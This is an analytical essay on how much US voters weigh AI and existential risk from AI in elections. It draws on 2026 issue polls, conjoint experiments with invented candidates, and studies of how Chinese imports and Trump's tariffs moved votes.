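The evidence is thinner for AI in general. Blue Rose's surveys show that people worry about AI and about money, which could reflect one combined fear or two separate ones. But in March 2026, 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, while only 52 percent were concerned about a job loss within a year for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since "any reason" includes AI. Mentioning AI apparently made people more worried, so people have some fear of AI that a general question about the economy doesn't capture.

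Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, describing a broader feeling among voters that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. A candidate could appeal to that mood by promising to keep AI under human control or by promising a referendum on every new data center.

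If people vote against AI because it raises their bills, a candidate can win them over by making technology companies pay for their own electricity, which would do nothing to reduce the risk of human extinction. Economic worries about AI may also leave less room for extinction risk in speeches and advertisements.

### Who makes up the AI issue public

The group of voters who put AI first is too small for ordinary polls to describe. Three percent of TrueDot's sample is about 59 people, so any percentage calculated from that group has a margin of error of around 13 points. In the larger AP Voter Poll, even 1 percent of respondents would be 800 people, but its question was whether data centers were crucial, and about a quarter of voters said yes.

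More is known about people who oppose data centers, a much larger group that overlaps with the voters who care most about AI. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* cites a July Politico poll in which 53 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed development within three miles of their home. Pew also found that Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to dislike officials who support data centers.

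The voters who give AI the most weight probably lean Democratic, but perhaps only for now. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October survey. Voters whose party is out of power and who want to punish the president tend to find most issues urgent. Some of the Democrats who called data centers extremely important may feel less strongly under a Democratic president.

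Age and occupation may matter too. Mamo told the Newsweek audience that younger union members in Michigan feared what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had heard similar fears from students, including skilled programmers. These are anecdotes, and they are about work, but they fit the sharp rise in concern among adults under 30.

Voters whose main concern is catastrophe must be a small part of this public. In the poll Jain analyzed, 27 percent of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Even if 3 percent of voters put AI first and all did so because they feared extinction, they would make up only one in nine of those who think extinction is likely. The real proportion is surely lower, since many of the 3 percent were thinking of electricity bills.

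### Whether the low ranking will last

Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more importance among voters over the previous year than any of the other 38 issues it tracked, though AI started near the bottom, where an issue has the most room to rise. Reason similarly argues, about NBC's 3 percent, that nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024. It has no poll from that year to support the claim, but the claim is plausible.

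Data centers have also quickly become a political issue. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, nearly half expected data centers to become a campaign issue in their area within five years, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), candidates in both parties were already running advertisements against them by August 2026, and opinion had gone from cautiously optimistic to largely negative.

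The war in Iran, which had only just begun in March 2026, rose faster still and was among the top three issues in Gallup's ratings by October. The European Union rose more slowly as an issue in Britain. In the early 2010s, few voters named it when Ipsos asked them each month, in an open question, about the important issues facing the country. After the 2016 referendum on leaving, it was the leading issue for much of the next three years. In both cases something happened that people could not ignore, and politicians then had to take a position on it.

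The warnings of September 2026 did not have that effect. The 3 percent results from NBC and TrueDot came in October, after the resignation at Anthropic and weeks of statements about humanity's survival. Both polls asked about data centers, so they could have missed a rise in concern about superintelligence, but Cygnal asked about AI itself after the election and found 1 percent. Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to make voters rank an issue above rent and a war.

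AI overall will probably rank higher by 2028, especially if unemployment rises and people blame AI. It is less clear whether voters will give existential risk a higher priority. If Jain is right that opinion will move once voters see the danger for themselves, a serious accident that people survived could raise the issue as fast as the war rose. Without such an accident, candidates may find it easiest to win over voters whose concerns about AI are bills and jobs, and some of these voters will lose interest if electricity gets cheaper or the construction moves elsewhere.

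## Survey questions and experiments that test candidates' positions

Most American voters tell pollsters that presidential candidates should have a plan for AI, but these answers don't measure how many voters would switch candidates over it. Experiments with hypothetical candidates come closer to measuring this. No published experiment appears to have varied candidates' positions on existential risk from AI, so the most relevant ones concern foreign policy and democratic principles.

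### What voters say they want from a candidate

In December 2026 Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, released a poll with PF Global under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown," in the same series on the 2028 election as Stokel-Walker's guide to the candidates. A president could back a slowdown by signing a treaty, licensing large training runs or giving a speech, so voters who want the next president to back one may want different things. They may also vote for a nominee who would do none of these, if they prefer that nominee on prices or immigration.

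Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, written for the Rainey Center, a policy research organization, reports that 81 percent of voters consider it essential or important for the 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines regulation with job protection, someone who cares only about jobs would answer yes. The question also doesn't specify what the plan should contain, so Vance could meet the requirement with a plan to beat China and retrain workers.

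Democratic primary voters are even keener on plans. Hart Research polled 3,011 of them in six early-voting states between October 26 and November 3, 2026, according to *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026), a Korean account of an Axios story. The poll found that 91 percent thought the nominee should have an AI plan, and 88 percent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Who Decides, a group that favors AI regulation, shared the results with Democratic strategists and labor unions at a meeting in San Francisco, and one organizer said people left convinced 2028 would be "the AI election." If anything, the 91 percent figure is evidence against that, because when nearly all primary voters want a plan, every contender will publish one, and voters won't be able to choose between candidates by whether they have one.

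A more useful result from the same poll is that 83 percent wanted the nominee to refuse money from AI companies. Refusing means giving up campaign money, and voters can check whether a candidate has done it. If one contender refused and rivals didn't, primary voters would have a real difference to act on, though not one about extinction.

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* covers places where a few votes could decide who controls Congress. The institute, which campaigns for government oversight of catastrophic AI risks, surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states in February. In both surveys 81 percent preferred guardrails on AI, while 8 percent in the districts and 6 percent in the states preferred no regulation. Hardly any candidate defends having no regulation, so a voter could rarely use this preference to choose between two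 candidates. A toss-up district also usually has about equal numbers of loyal Democrats and loyal Republicans, rather than a large number of undecided voters.

Only one of these polls is directly about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and found that 58 percent were opposed to companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, suggested that such fears might influence the midterms. Issue rankings taken in October showed little sign of that. When the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this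 the AI election?*.

### Disliking a position and voting against it

Pew Research Center asked registered voters how they felt about elected officials who support building data centers in their area, rather than about the policy itself. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent disliked such officials and 8 percent liked them, while the rest had no strong feeling either way or gave no answer. The share who disliked them was 75 percent among Democratic voters and 44 percent among Republican voters. Another 14 percent of Republican voters liked them.

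Voters put up with a great deal from their own party, so those figures don't necessarily mean heavy losses at the polls. In the same Pew survey, about a quarter of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 now had an unfavorable view of the Republican Party. Only 12 percent of that group planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, while 49 percent still backed the Republican, 25 percent weren't sure and 14 percent wanted some other candidate. Disliking the party's position on a single policy will probably send an even smaller share to the opposition.

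Views of Trump follow the same pattern. In *Trump and AI*, a web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September 2026, 73 percent of Republicans said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Only 28 percent of them thought Trump did so, and 42 percent thought he put innovation first. Yet 77 percent of Republicans approved of him as president, while 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. At least 37 percent of Republicans therefore approved of Trump without approving of his AI policy, though many of these had no opinion on the policy.

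### Why "more likely to vote for" overstates the effect

Campaigns and advocacy groups often ask voters directly whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate who supports a given policy. The results look impressive but are weak evidence of how the policy would affect votes. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* that when pollsters ask people how much something has changed their view, many report the view itself. For example, a lifelong Republican who wants a ban on superintelligence may say she is "more likely" to vote for a Democratic nominee who supports one, but still vote Republican.

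Suppose 45 of every 100 voters are sure to vote Democratic, 45 are sure to vote Republican and 10 are undecided. If 70 of the 100, including 7 of the undecided, say they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backs a ban, then backing a ban can gain a candidate at most 7 votes, and none if the rival backs one too.

Graham and Coppock instead ask people how they would vote now and how they would have voted if they had not known about the position. They found that the difference between the two answers is a much less biased estimate of the position's effect. TrueDot's split-sample test on data centers is consistent with this finding.

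Surveys can be badly wrong about how people vote, even when they use invented candidates and random assignment. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) pooled experiments that told people a politician was corrupt. This lowered the politician's vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, but by approximately zero in field experiments, where researchers informed voters before a real election. Some of those voters never read the information, so the field experiments may understate its effect. But rejecting a corrupt politician in a real election may also mean giving up one's party, a preferred tax policy or a new road, which survey respondents don't have to do.

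### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment makes respondents face some of those trade-offs. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out the version most political scientists use in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). For an election, it goes like this:

1. Researchers list the attributes of a candidate, such as party, experience, tax policy and AI policy, and the values each can take.
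2. For each of two candidates, a computer picks a value of every attribute at random.
3. The respondent sees the two candidates side by side and has to choose one.
4. The respondent does this several more times, with new candidates each time.
5. Researchers compare how often people chose candidates with one value of an attribute and candidates with another.

The method is also used outside elections. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) showed respondents eight pairs of AI hiring systems that differed on six attributes, including the error rate and the right to appeal to a human.

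The main result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes from a baseline value to another. The average covers all respondents, all combinations of the candidate's other attributes and all opponents. If people choose 53 percent of the candidates who would ban superintelligence and 47 percent of those who wouldn't, the AMCE of supporting the ban is 6 percentage points. Because the computer assigns this position at random, candidates who support the ban and those who don't are alike on average in party, experience and everything else.

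Having to choose also makes it harder for respondents to give answers just because they sound respectable. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a conjoint experiment with people who have hired staff, explains that respondents can't keep picking the socially acceptable option without giving up something else they want. For example, a voter who wants to sound responsible about AI must sometimes choose a candidate from a party they don't support.

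There is some evidence that conjoint surveys predict real votes. Some Swiss towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether to naturalize individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) found that a paired conjoint survey closely reproduced the effects of nationality and other traits in those referendums. But the Swiss voters had much the same information as the survey respondents and weren't choosing between parties, whereas an American voter in November 2028 may never have read either nominee's position on AI training runs.

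Leaving party out of the experiment would make the results less reliable. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018) that people who learn one fact about a subject guess others from it. Many respondents would assume that a candidate who wants an AI treaty with China is a Democrat, and researchers would then mistake the effect of party for an effect of the treaty position.

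### An intense minority and a mild majority

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) object to how researchers often describe the average marginal component effect (AMCE), showing in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a position can have a positive AMCE even though most respondents oppose it. The AMCE combines how many people favor a position with how strongly they feel, so a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

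In a simple example, 100 voters choose between two candidates described only by their party and whether they would ban superintelligence. Forty voters always choose a candidate who supports the ban over one who doesn't, and consider party only when the candidates agree on the ban. The other 60 mildly oppose the ban, but consider it only when both candidates belong to the same party. Each group divides evenly between the two parties, and a computer assigns each attribute by a coin toss.

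For a voter in the minority, supporting the ban raises a candidate's chance of being chosen from 25 to 75 percent, a gain of 50 points. For a voter in the majority it lowers the chance from 62.5 to 37.5 percent, a loss of 25 points, because half the time the parties differ and the ban doesn't matter. The AMCE is therefore

0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 20 − 15 = +5 percentage points.

The ban "raises a candidate's chances by 5 points," and 60 percent of voters are against it. The average hides two very different kinds of contest:

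| Contest between a candidate who supports the ban and one who opposes it | Vote for the supporter |
|---|---|
| Both candidates from the same party | 40% |
| Candidates from different parties | 70% |
| Average of the two | 55% |

(The average in the table is 5 points above an even split, which is the AMCE. An AMCE of 5 points thus means a 10-point lead in the contests where the candidates differ.)

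A minority of 40 percent who put AI first is far larger than any poll has found. But a smaller minority can make the AMCE positive if the majority cares about more things. If everyone else ranks five other two-way attributes ahead of the ban, AI decides their choice only when the candidates tie on all five, which happens in one of 32 pairs on average. The AMCE is then positive if the minority exceeds one voter in 33, or about 3 percent. A minority of 4 percent would produce an AMCE of only half a point, which few surveys could distinguish from zero.

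Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik conclude that researchers should stop treating a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) as evidence that most voters prefer a position, or that a candidate who adopts it would beat an otherwise identical rival.

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023) accept that the AMCE doesn't measure majority preference, but reply that it measures something election scholars usually care about more, an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share. They consider it an advantage that the AMCE reflects the intensity of preferences, because election results do too. Candidates who differ on only one attribute almost never face each other, so a mild preference rarely decides a voter's choice, while a strong one often does. The paper also shows how to separately estimate an attribute's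 effect on a candidate's probability of winning.

Bansak and his colleagues have the stronger argument about how AI positions affect votes. A campaign manager deciding whether a nominee should back the ban wants to know about the 70 percent. The objection still matters after the election, since a president elected with the help of the 40 would have no majority for the ban and might struggle to get it through Congress. It also matters in a primary, where party no longer outweighs mild preferences, so in the example above the position that wins the general election would lose the nomination.

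The proportions may be reversed for AI. Polls suggest that a majority mildly favors strict rules, and the strongest opponents may be investors, engineers and construction workers whose income depends on the industry. An AMCE could then understate how many voters want limits.

### Foreign policy positions

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo 2020) reports experiments in which citizens in Israel evaluated invented parties and citizens in the United States evaluated invented candidates, with many attributes varied at random. In both countries, security policy affected people's choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than race, gender or experience. Political scientists had once thought that voters in democracies paid too little attention to foreign affairs to reward or punish candidates over them. In another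 experiment, members of Israel's parliament read about a made-up crisis, with different members given different information about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and expected serious political damage if they defied the public.

Voters do care about foreign policy when someone brings it to their attention. This is encouraging for a candidate who wants to campaign on an agreement with Beijing, but Israelis and Americans have long experience of war and almost none of AI treaties. Respondents can picture what would follow if a candidate would "strike first," but probably not what would follow from "a verified cap on training compute."

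Support for an agreement also depends on who proposes it. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, asked Americans about a hypothetical president dealing with China, and varied whether he had a hawkish or dovish reputation and whether he tried to reconcile. Hawks lost less support for making peace than doves did. People had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when it came from a hawk, and saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks had this advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

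This fits the politics of 2026 rather well. Trump could open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Xi without much risk of looking weak, and a Republican nominee who proposed mutual limits would probably have some of the same protection. A Democrat making the same proposal would need to look tough on something else, perhaps export controls. However, Mattes and Weeks measured approval of a sitting president, which can shift without changing how anyone votes.

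### Whether voters leave their party over a principle

Democracy may be the closest parallel to AI existential risk as a voting issue. Nearly all Americans say they value democracy, much as nearly all want humans to stay in control of AI. The question is whether they will give up other things they want in a candidate to protect it.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, had about 1,700 Americans choose between pairs of invented candidates. The candidates varied in party, positions on economic and social policy, and personal traits. Some also favored an undemocratic action, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

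On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. But random assignment produces many pairings that never occur in real politics, such as a Democrat who is to the right of the Republican on taxes. When Graham and Svolik looked only at the kinds of pairings American voters actually face, the loss was 3.5 percent. Only about 13 percent of respondents were willing to reject an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting against their own party.

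They then checked the finding against a real event, the 2017 special election in Montana. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. Gianforte did a little worse among the later voters but still won.

A nominee who declines to limit AI training would probably lose no more of their party's voters than one who closes polling stations, at least until a disaster changes how voters see the issue. American schools teach children to value democracy, and the candidates in the experiment openly broke its rules. Declining to limit AI training breaks no rule, and the nominee can argue that limits would help Beijing.

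Small losses can still decide a presidential election. If a candidate with half the vote lost 3.5 percent of those votes to the rival, the margin would change by 3.5 points. Trump beat Harris in the national popular vote by about 1.5 points. However, Graham and Svolik expected everyone in their experiment to dislike the undemocratic position. A position on AI attracts some voters and repels others, so its effect on the margin depends on the difference between the votes gained and the votes lost.

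### What experiments on AI have tested so far

Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment chose between regulatory proposals without party labels or politicians' names. They could choose safety over innovation without giving up anything else they might want from a government, except perhaps their preferred regulator. The 12-point gap in favor of safety therefore doesn't measure how much support a candidate would gain by promising to prioritize safety.

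Some of their other results would help in designing a study of candidates. They asked separately about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and people preferred safety about equally strongly in all three. The preference for international over national rules was modest for the workplace and policing and stronger for warfare, which suggests that a candidate could more easily win support for an agreement with China about weapons than for one about commercial AI. People who saw AI as riskier also cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. The finding about ideology comes from pooled data from seven countries and may not hold for the United States in an election year, after Trump called the warnings a hoax.

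*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to candidates, though it concerns how parties use AI. Americans who were told about campaigns using AI to deceive voters strongly disliked the practice, and learning about it increased support for stopping AI development. But the parties responsible suffered no substantial loss of favor, and people mostly forgave their own side, as they did with data centers and democracy.

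### An experiment on AI risk and China together

A study that tested both subjects would have to separate positions that campaigns usually bundle. In particular, it would have to distinguish a candidate who would stop only if China does from one who would stop regardless, because the race argument is much stronger against the second. A possible list of attributes is:

| Attribute | Possible values |
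|---|---|
| Party | Democrat; Republican |
| Rules for AI companies | No new rules; outside audits; a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe |
| Main concern about AI | Jobs and electricity bills; loss of human control |
| AI and China | Build it before China does; hold talks and keep a hotline; stop if China does, with inspectors; stop whatever China does |
| Cost of living | Two or three plans close to the parties' real ones |
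| Immigration | Two or three plans close to the parties' real ones |
| Experience | Governor; senator; business executive |

The researchers would have to exclude contradictory combinations, such as a candidate who wants no new rules but would stop development whatever China does. They should also report results for realistic pairings separately, as Graham and Svolik did. To represent a primary, they should run a second version in which both candidates belong to the same party.

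The value with inspectors is especially important. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve ran a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that support for an agreement grew with the number of countries taking part. If AI is similar, supporting a mutual halt might do a candidate little harm or even help, while supporting a unilateral one would hurt. No experiment with candidates has established this, which is what a politician in Ossoff's position most needs to know.

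Respondents should also see how an opponent would attack a candidate's position. After the first choice, half of them could read, for example, that China will cheat and American inspectors won't notice, and then choose again. Another group could see only the candidates' names and parties at first and click on whichever positions they wanted to read. If one person in twenty clicked on AI, even a large effect among those readers would change few votes in a real campaign. Researchers should ask how important AI is to respondents in a separate survey, weeks before they see any candidates, so that they don't adjust their answers to fit their choice.

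These tests need a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point effect for an attribute with two values, researchers need about 39,000 choices, or about 4,000 people making ten choices each. Testing whether a ban is more popular when it comes with a Chinese commitment takes about four times as many choices for an effect of the same size. A sample of 4,000 is easily enough, though, to tell whether people who put AI first would cross party lines or only say that AI matters most. If they are 3 percent of the electorate, the sample would include about 120 of them, and their 1,200 choices would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 points.

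The best time to run an experiment with invented candidates is before the primaries begin. Once each party has a nominee with a known position on superintelligence, loyal voters will start to adopt that position. An invented Republican who wants a treaty with Beijing will then seem either predictable or implausible, depending on the real Republican nominee's position.

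## Elections of national leaders in which AI or China was an issue

No survey evidence suggests that existential risk from AI has decided an election for president or prime minister. China has had more influence. Republican presidential candidates gained about one percentage point in parts of the United States exposed to Chinese imports, and later in parts protected by tariffs on those imports. Those votes were about factories and tariffs, and neither major party was offering an agreement with Beijing on anything like AI.

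### The 2024 US presidential election

The two largest surveys of voters in 2024 gave people little opportunity to mention AI. The NBC News exit poll offered five issues, according to the Miami Herald, and AI was not one of them. Preliminary results in NBC Los Angeles' *NBC News Exit Poll* (2024) show that 4 percent of voters chose foreign policy as their most important issue. Trump won most of this group, but it was too small to matter much, since a 60 to 40 split would add only 0.8 points to his national margin.

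AP VoteCast, the forerunner of the AP Voter Poll, surveyed more than 110,000 voters. About half called the future of democracy the single most important factor in their vote (PBS, 2024), but the phrase is misleading because voters could apply it to several factors. In Dayton Daily News' *AP VoteCast*, about half of Trump's voters applied it to high prices, about half to the border with Mexico, and a third to democracy. None of the factors reported for either candidate's voters concerned AI.

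| Survey | What people were asked | Leading answers | Foreign policy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Which of five issues mattered most | Democracy 35%, economy 31% | 4% | Not offered |
| AP VoteCast | The most important issue facing the country | Economy and jobs 39%, immigration about 20% | Not a leading answer | Not a leading answer |
| McLaughlin & Associates, 508 Trump voters | The single most important reason for voting for Trump | Immigration and the border 13%, in second place | About 1% | No category |

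The 39 percent comes from KFF's analysis of VoteCast. The last row comes from *National Post-Elect* (2024), a survey by the Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates. The firm sorted voters' reasons into more than twenty categories, some as loose as "Good/Like," so AI would probably have had a category if many people had named it. About 1 percent of the sample, or roughly five people, gave a reason related to foreign policy.

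Even the voters who named foreign policy may not have been thinking of China. ABC News' *Most voters think the economy is poor* (2024) describes an October AP-NORC poll that asked which nominee would better handle the Middle East. A Michigan Democrat who called foreign affairs her top issue told the reporters she worried about Russia, Iran, North Korea and Trump's attitude to NATO.

When pollsters did ask about AI during the campaign, they often asked about chatbots as a source of news. *Most in new survey wary of AI-powered election information* (Fortinsky, 2024) reports that 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC survey that September had little or no confidence that information from AI was reliable. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Digital Future Daily, 2024) describes a July poll that came closer to policy, in which nearly 1,000 people rated the sometimes conflicting views on AI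 that Trump and his allies had expressed. It measured which of those views people liked, but not whether they preferred Trump or Harris on AI. Polls comparing the two nominees on AI seem to have been rare, if anyone published one at all.

Some people may have voted on AI in 2024 without the exit polls showing it. Someone who backed Trump because he promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI could only have told the exit pollsters that the economy mattered most. But if there had been many such voters, they would probably have shown up in McLaughlin's categories.

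### Chinese imports and the presidential vote

Much better evidence exists on China and jobs. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied how competition from Chinese imports affected American politics after 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. The resulting loss of American factory jobs was concentrated in places that made the same goods, such as furniture and textiles.

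The researchers divided the country into commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. For each zone, they calculated how much imports from China had grown in the industries that employed local people at the start of the period. Because imports also rise when American demand does, they isolated the growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export. They then compared changes in the vote between more and less exposed counties with similar populations, industries and voting histories.

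In presidential elections, counties more exposed to Chinese trade moved toward the Republicans. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure shifted about 0.9 points more toward them than one at the 25th from 2000 to 2008, and about 1 point more from 2000 to 2016. Both estimates fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the true effect could be close to zero. Che and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that exposure to Chinese trade hurt Republican presidential candidates in elections from 1992 to 2008.

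An effect of this size could still have decided the 2016 election. In a related calculation, Autor and his coauthors found that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. They caution that this assumes everything else about the election, including the nominees, would have stayed the same.

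These votes are hard to interpret as support for a tougher China policy, because the Republican who gained in exposed counties in 2008 was John McCain, a committed free trader. Autor and colleagues suggest that economic distress strengthened people's attachment to racial and cultural groups, which helped the right among white voters. Their results for Congress fit this explanation. Exposed areas with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while other exposed areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both.

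### The tariffs of 2018 and 2019

Trump's first-term tariffs are closer to a test of China policy, because voters knew the president had chosen them. Between 2018 and 2019, the average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1 to 21.0 percent, and China's average tariff on American goods rose from 8.0 to 21.8 percent. American tariffs protected some local industries, while Chinese retaliation hurt others, especially farming.

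In *Did Trump's trade war impact the 2018 election?*, Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) used local employment to measure how exposed 3,108 counties were to retaliatory tariffs and how much American tariffs protected them. They compared these measures with the change in the Republican share of the House of Representatives vote between 2016 and 2018. Republicans lost support in the counties hit hardest by retaliation and made no noticeable gains in those protected by American tariffs. The losses were concentrated in competitive counties that Trump had narrowly lost.

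Blanchard and colleagues found that the trade war with China accounted for about 1 point of the Republicans' 5-point national decline and about ten of their lost seats, with a plausible range of three to sixteen. A new limit on deductions for state and local taxes lost them about fifteen seats, and health care about eight. The confrontation with China therefore affected the result about as much as either of these ordinary domestic disputes. But the voters who punished Republicans for the trade war were those whose industries had lost sales, so they were reacting to the economic harm it caused rather than judging its merits.

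In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about presidential elections. They compared Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2020 and 2024 with his share in 2016, across 722 commuting zones. At the average level of exposure, American tariffs added 0.81 points to Trump's share, Chinese retaliation subtracted 0.07, and farm subsidies added 0.04. Only the tariff and subsidy effects were statistically significant.

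The protected zones included much of the industrial Midwest, where elections are close. By these estimates, without the trade war Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes. He would still have become president but would have narrowly lost the national popular vote.

| Study | Contest | Kind of exposure | Estimated effect on Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
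| Autor and colleagues, 2020 | President, 2000 to 2016 | Chinese import competition | About +1 point in a more exposed county than in a less exposed one |
| Blanchard and colleagues | House, 2016 to 2018 | Chinese and other retaliation | About −1 point nationally, ten seats lost |
| Blanchard and colleagues | House, 2016 to 2018 | American tariff protection | None detected |
| Autor and colleagues, 2026 | President, 2016 to 2020 and 2024 | American tariff protection | +0.81 points at average exposure |

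The two tariff studies' findings differ partly because they cover different elections and different tariffs. Blanchard and colleagues measured tariffs up to October 2018, before the large increases of 2019. In a brief look at 2020, they also found that Trump did better in protected counties, but found no effect on House races. The evidence on the House is mixed, because a 2024 version of *Help for the Heartland?* reported that exposed regions had become more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Voters may also hold a president more responsible for tariffs than they do a local representative.

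The tariffs won votes, but five years later employment in the areas they protected was not measurably higher, and people there were no more likely than others to report that their income had improved. Autor and colleagues think voters rewarded Trump for confronting China and trying to defend American jobs. They cite an August 2019 poll in which 86 percent of Republican voters thought the United States had to confront China over trade, although 60 percent accepted that American consumers paid for the tariffs.

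They also argue that voters whose regions had suffered most from Chinese imports rewarded the tariffs most. The trade war raised Trump's vote share by 1.07 points in those regions and 0.46 points elsewhere. But those regions had more than twice as much tariff protection (0.075 against 0.032 on the study's index), which alone would account for the difference. The figures therefore don't show that past losses to China made voters respond more to the same amount of protection.

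### Why these votes are not a verdict on cooperation

The trade studies compare places, so they would not detect an effect of Trump's stance on China if it changed his vote share by the same amount everywhere. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this about the trade war's rhetoric. Such studies can show that a town with a protected steel mill moved toward Trump more than a town without one, but not how the country as a whole judged his China policy.

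Researchers can look for local responses to Chinese imports and data centers because exposure to the imports and the number of data centers vary by county. The same method would not work for existential risk from AI, because human extinction would affect every county equally.

Voters also had no cooperative alternative to Trump, because Biden and Harris were tough on China too, though in somewhat different ways from him. Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs, and Harris promised to win the competition with China.

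If voters reward confrontation with China for its own sake, a candidate who supports an AI treaty could lose votes to an opponent who attacks it, even where no jobs depend on the treaty. The evidence that voters do this is suggestive at best. They may have valued the attempt to protect local industry, and an agreement on training superintelligence would leave that protection in place. A president can also combine confrontation with cooperation, as Trump did in 2026 when he opened a dialogue on AI with China after years of imposing tariffs on its goods.

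### Whether voters judge foreign policy at all

Political scientists once thought these questions hardly worth asking. After the Second World War, Gabriel Almond and Walter Lippmann argued that the public's views on foreign affairs were changeable, poorly informed and even dangerous. There was evidence, at least, that the public was poorly informed. At the height of the Korean War, when American soldiers were fighting Chinese ones, almost a quarter of Americans said they didn't know whether China had a Communist government.

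Presidential candidates spend a great deal of time on foreign policy, and Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida (1989) concluded in *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* that voters pay attention to it. For foreign policy to affect a vote, they argued, people must have real attitudes on the subject, have them in mind during the campaign, and see a clear difference between the candidates. These conditions are close to those in *The American Voter*.

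According to Baker (2000), for much of the electorate, attitudes on foreign policy were as available and accessible as those on domestic policy. These attitudes affected votes in 1980 and 1984, when Ronald Reagan ran against Jimmy Carter and then Walter Mondale.

Later research mostly supported them. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006) reviewed more than fifty years of work and concluded that people can and do vote on foreign policy when events and candidates draw attention to it and the parties offer distinct choices. It cites research by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro on 425 foreign policy questions that pollsters asked more than once between 1935 and 1982. Opinion moved by 6 points or less on about half of these questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public that changes its mind at random.

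The review also describes a 1967 study by Verba and colleagues, which found that 88 percent of Americans supported negotiating with the Vietcong and 81 percent opposed withdrawing American troops. Verba and colleagues saw a moderate public that wanted neither surrender nor escalation, though earlier scholars might have called it confused. Americans who now want both a lead over China and talks with it may be similarly sensible.

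Skeptics reply that foreign policy rarely decides who wins. UCLA's *Three ways foreign policy can impact the presidential primaries* (2016) summarizes political scientist Lynn Vavreck's argument that the economy usually drives the result, and that foreign policy tends to be secondary even when the economy doesn't. Vavreck cites John F. Kennedy, Nixon, Carter and George W. Bush, who all won their first terms although economic trends were against them, and argues that foreign policy was not the deciding factor in any of those elections.

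Aldrich and his coauthors ask whether foreign policy affects individual voters' choices, while Vavreck asks whether it changes the winner, so both sides can be right. A nominee's position on China could gain a million votes and lose a million others, affecting two million voters without changing the result.

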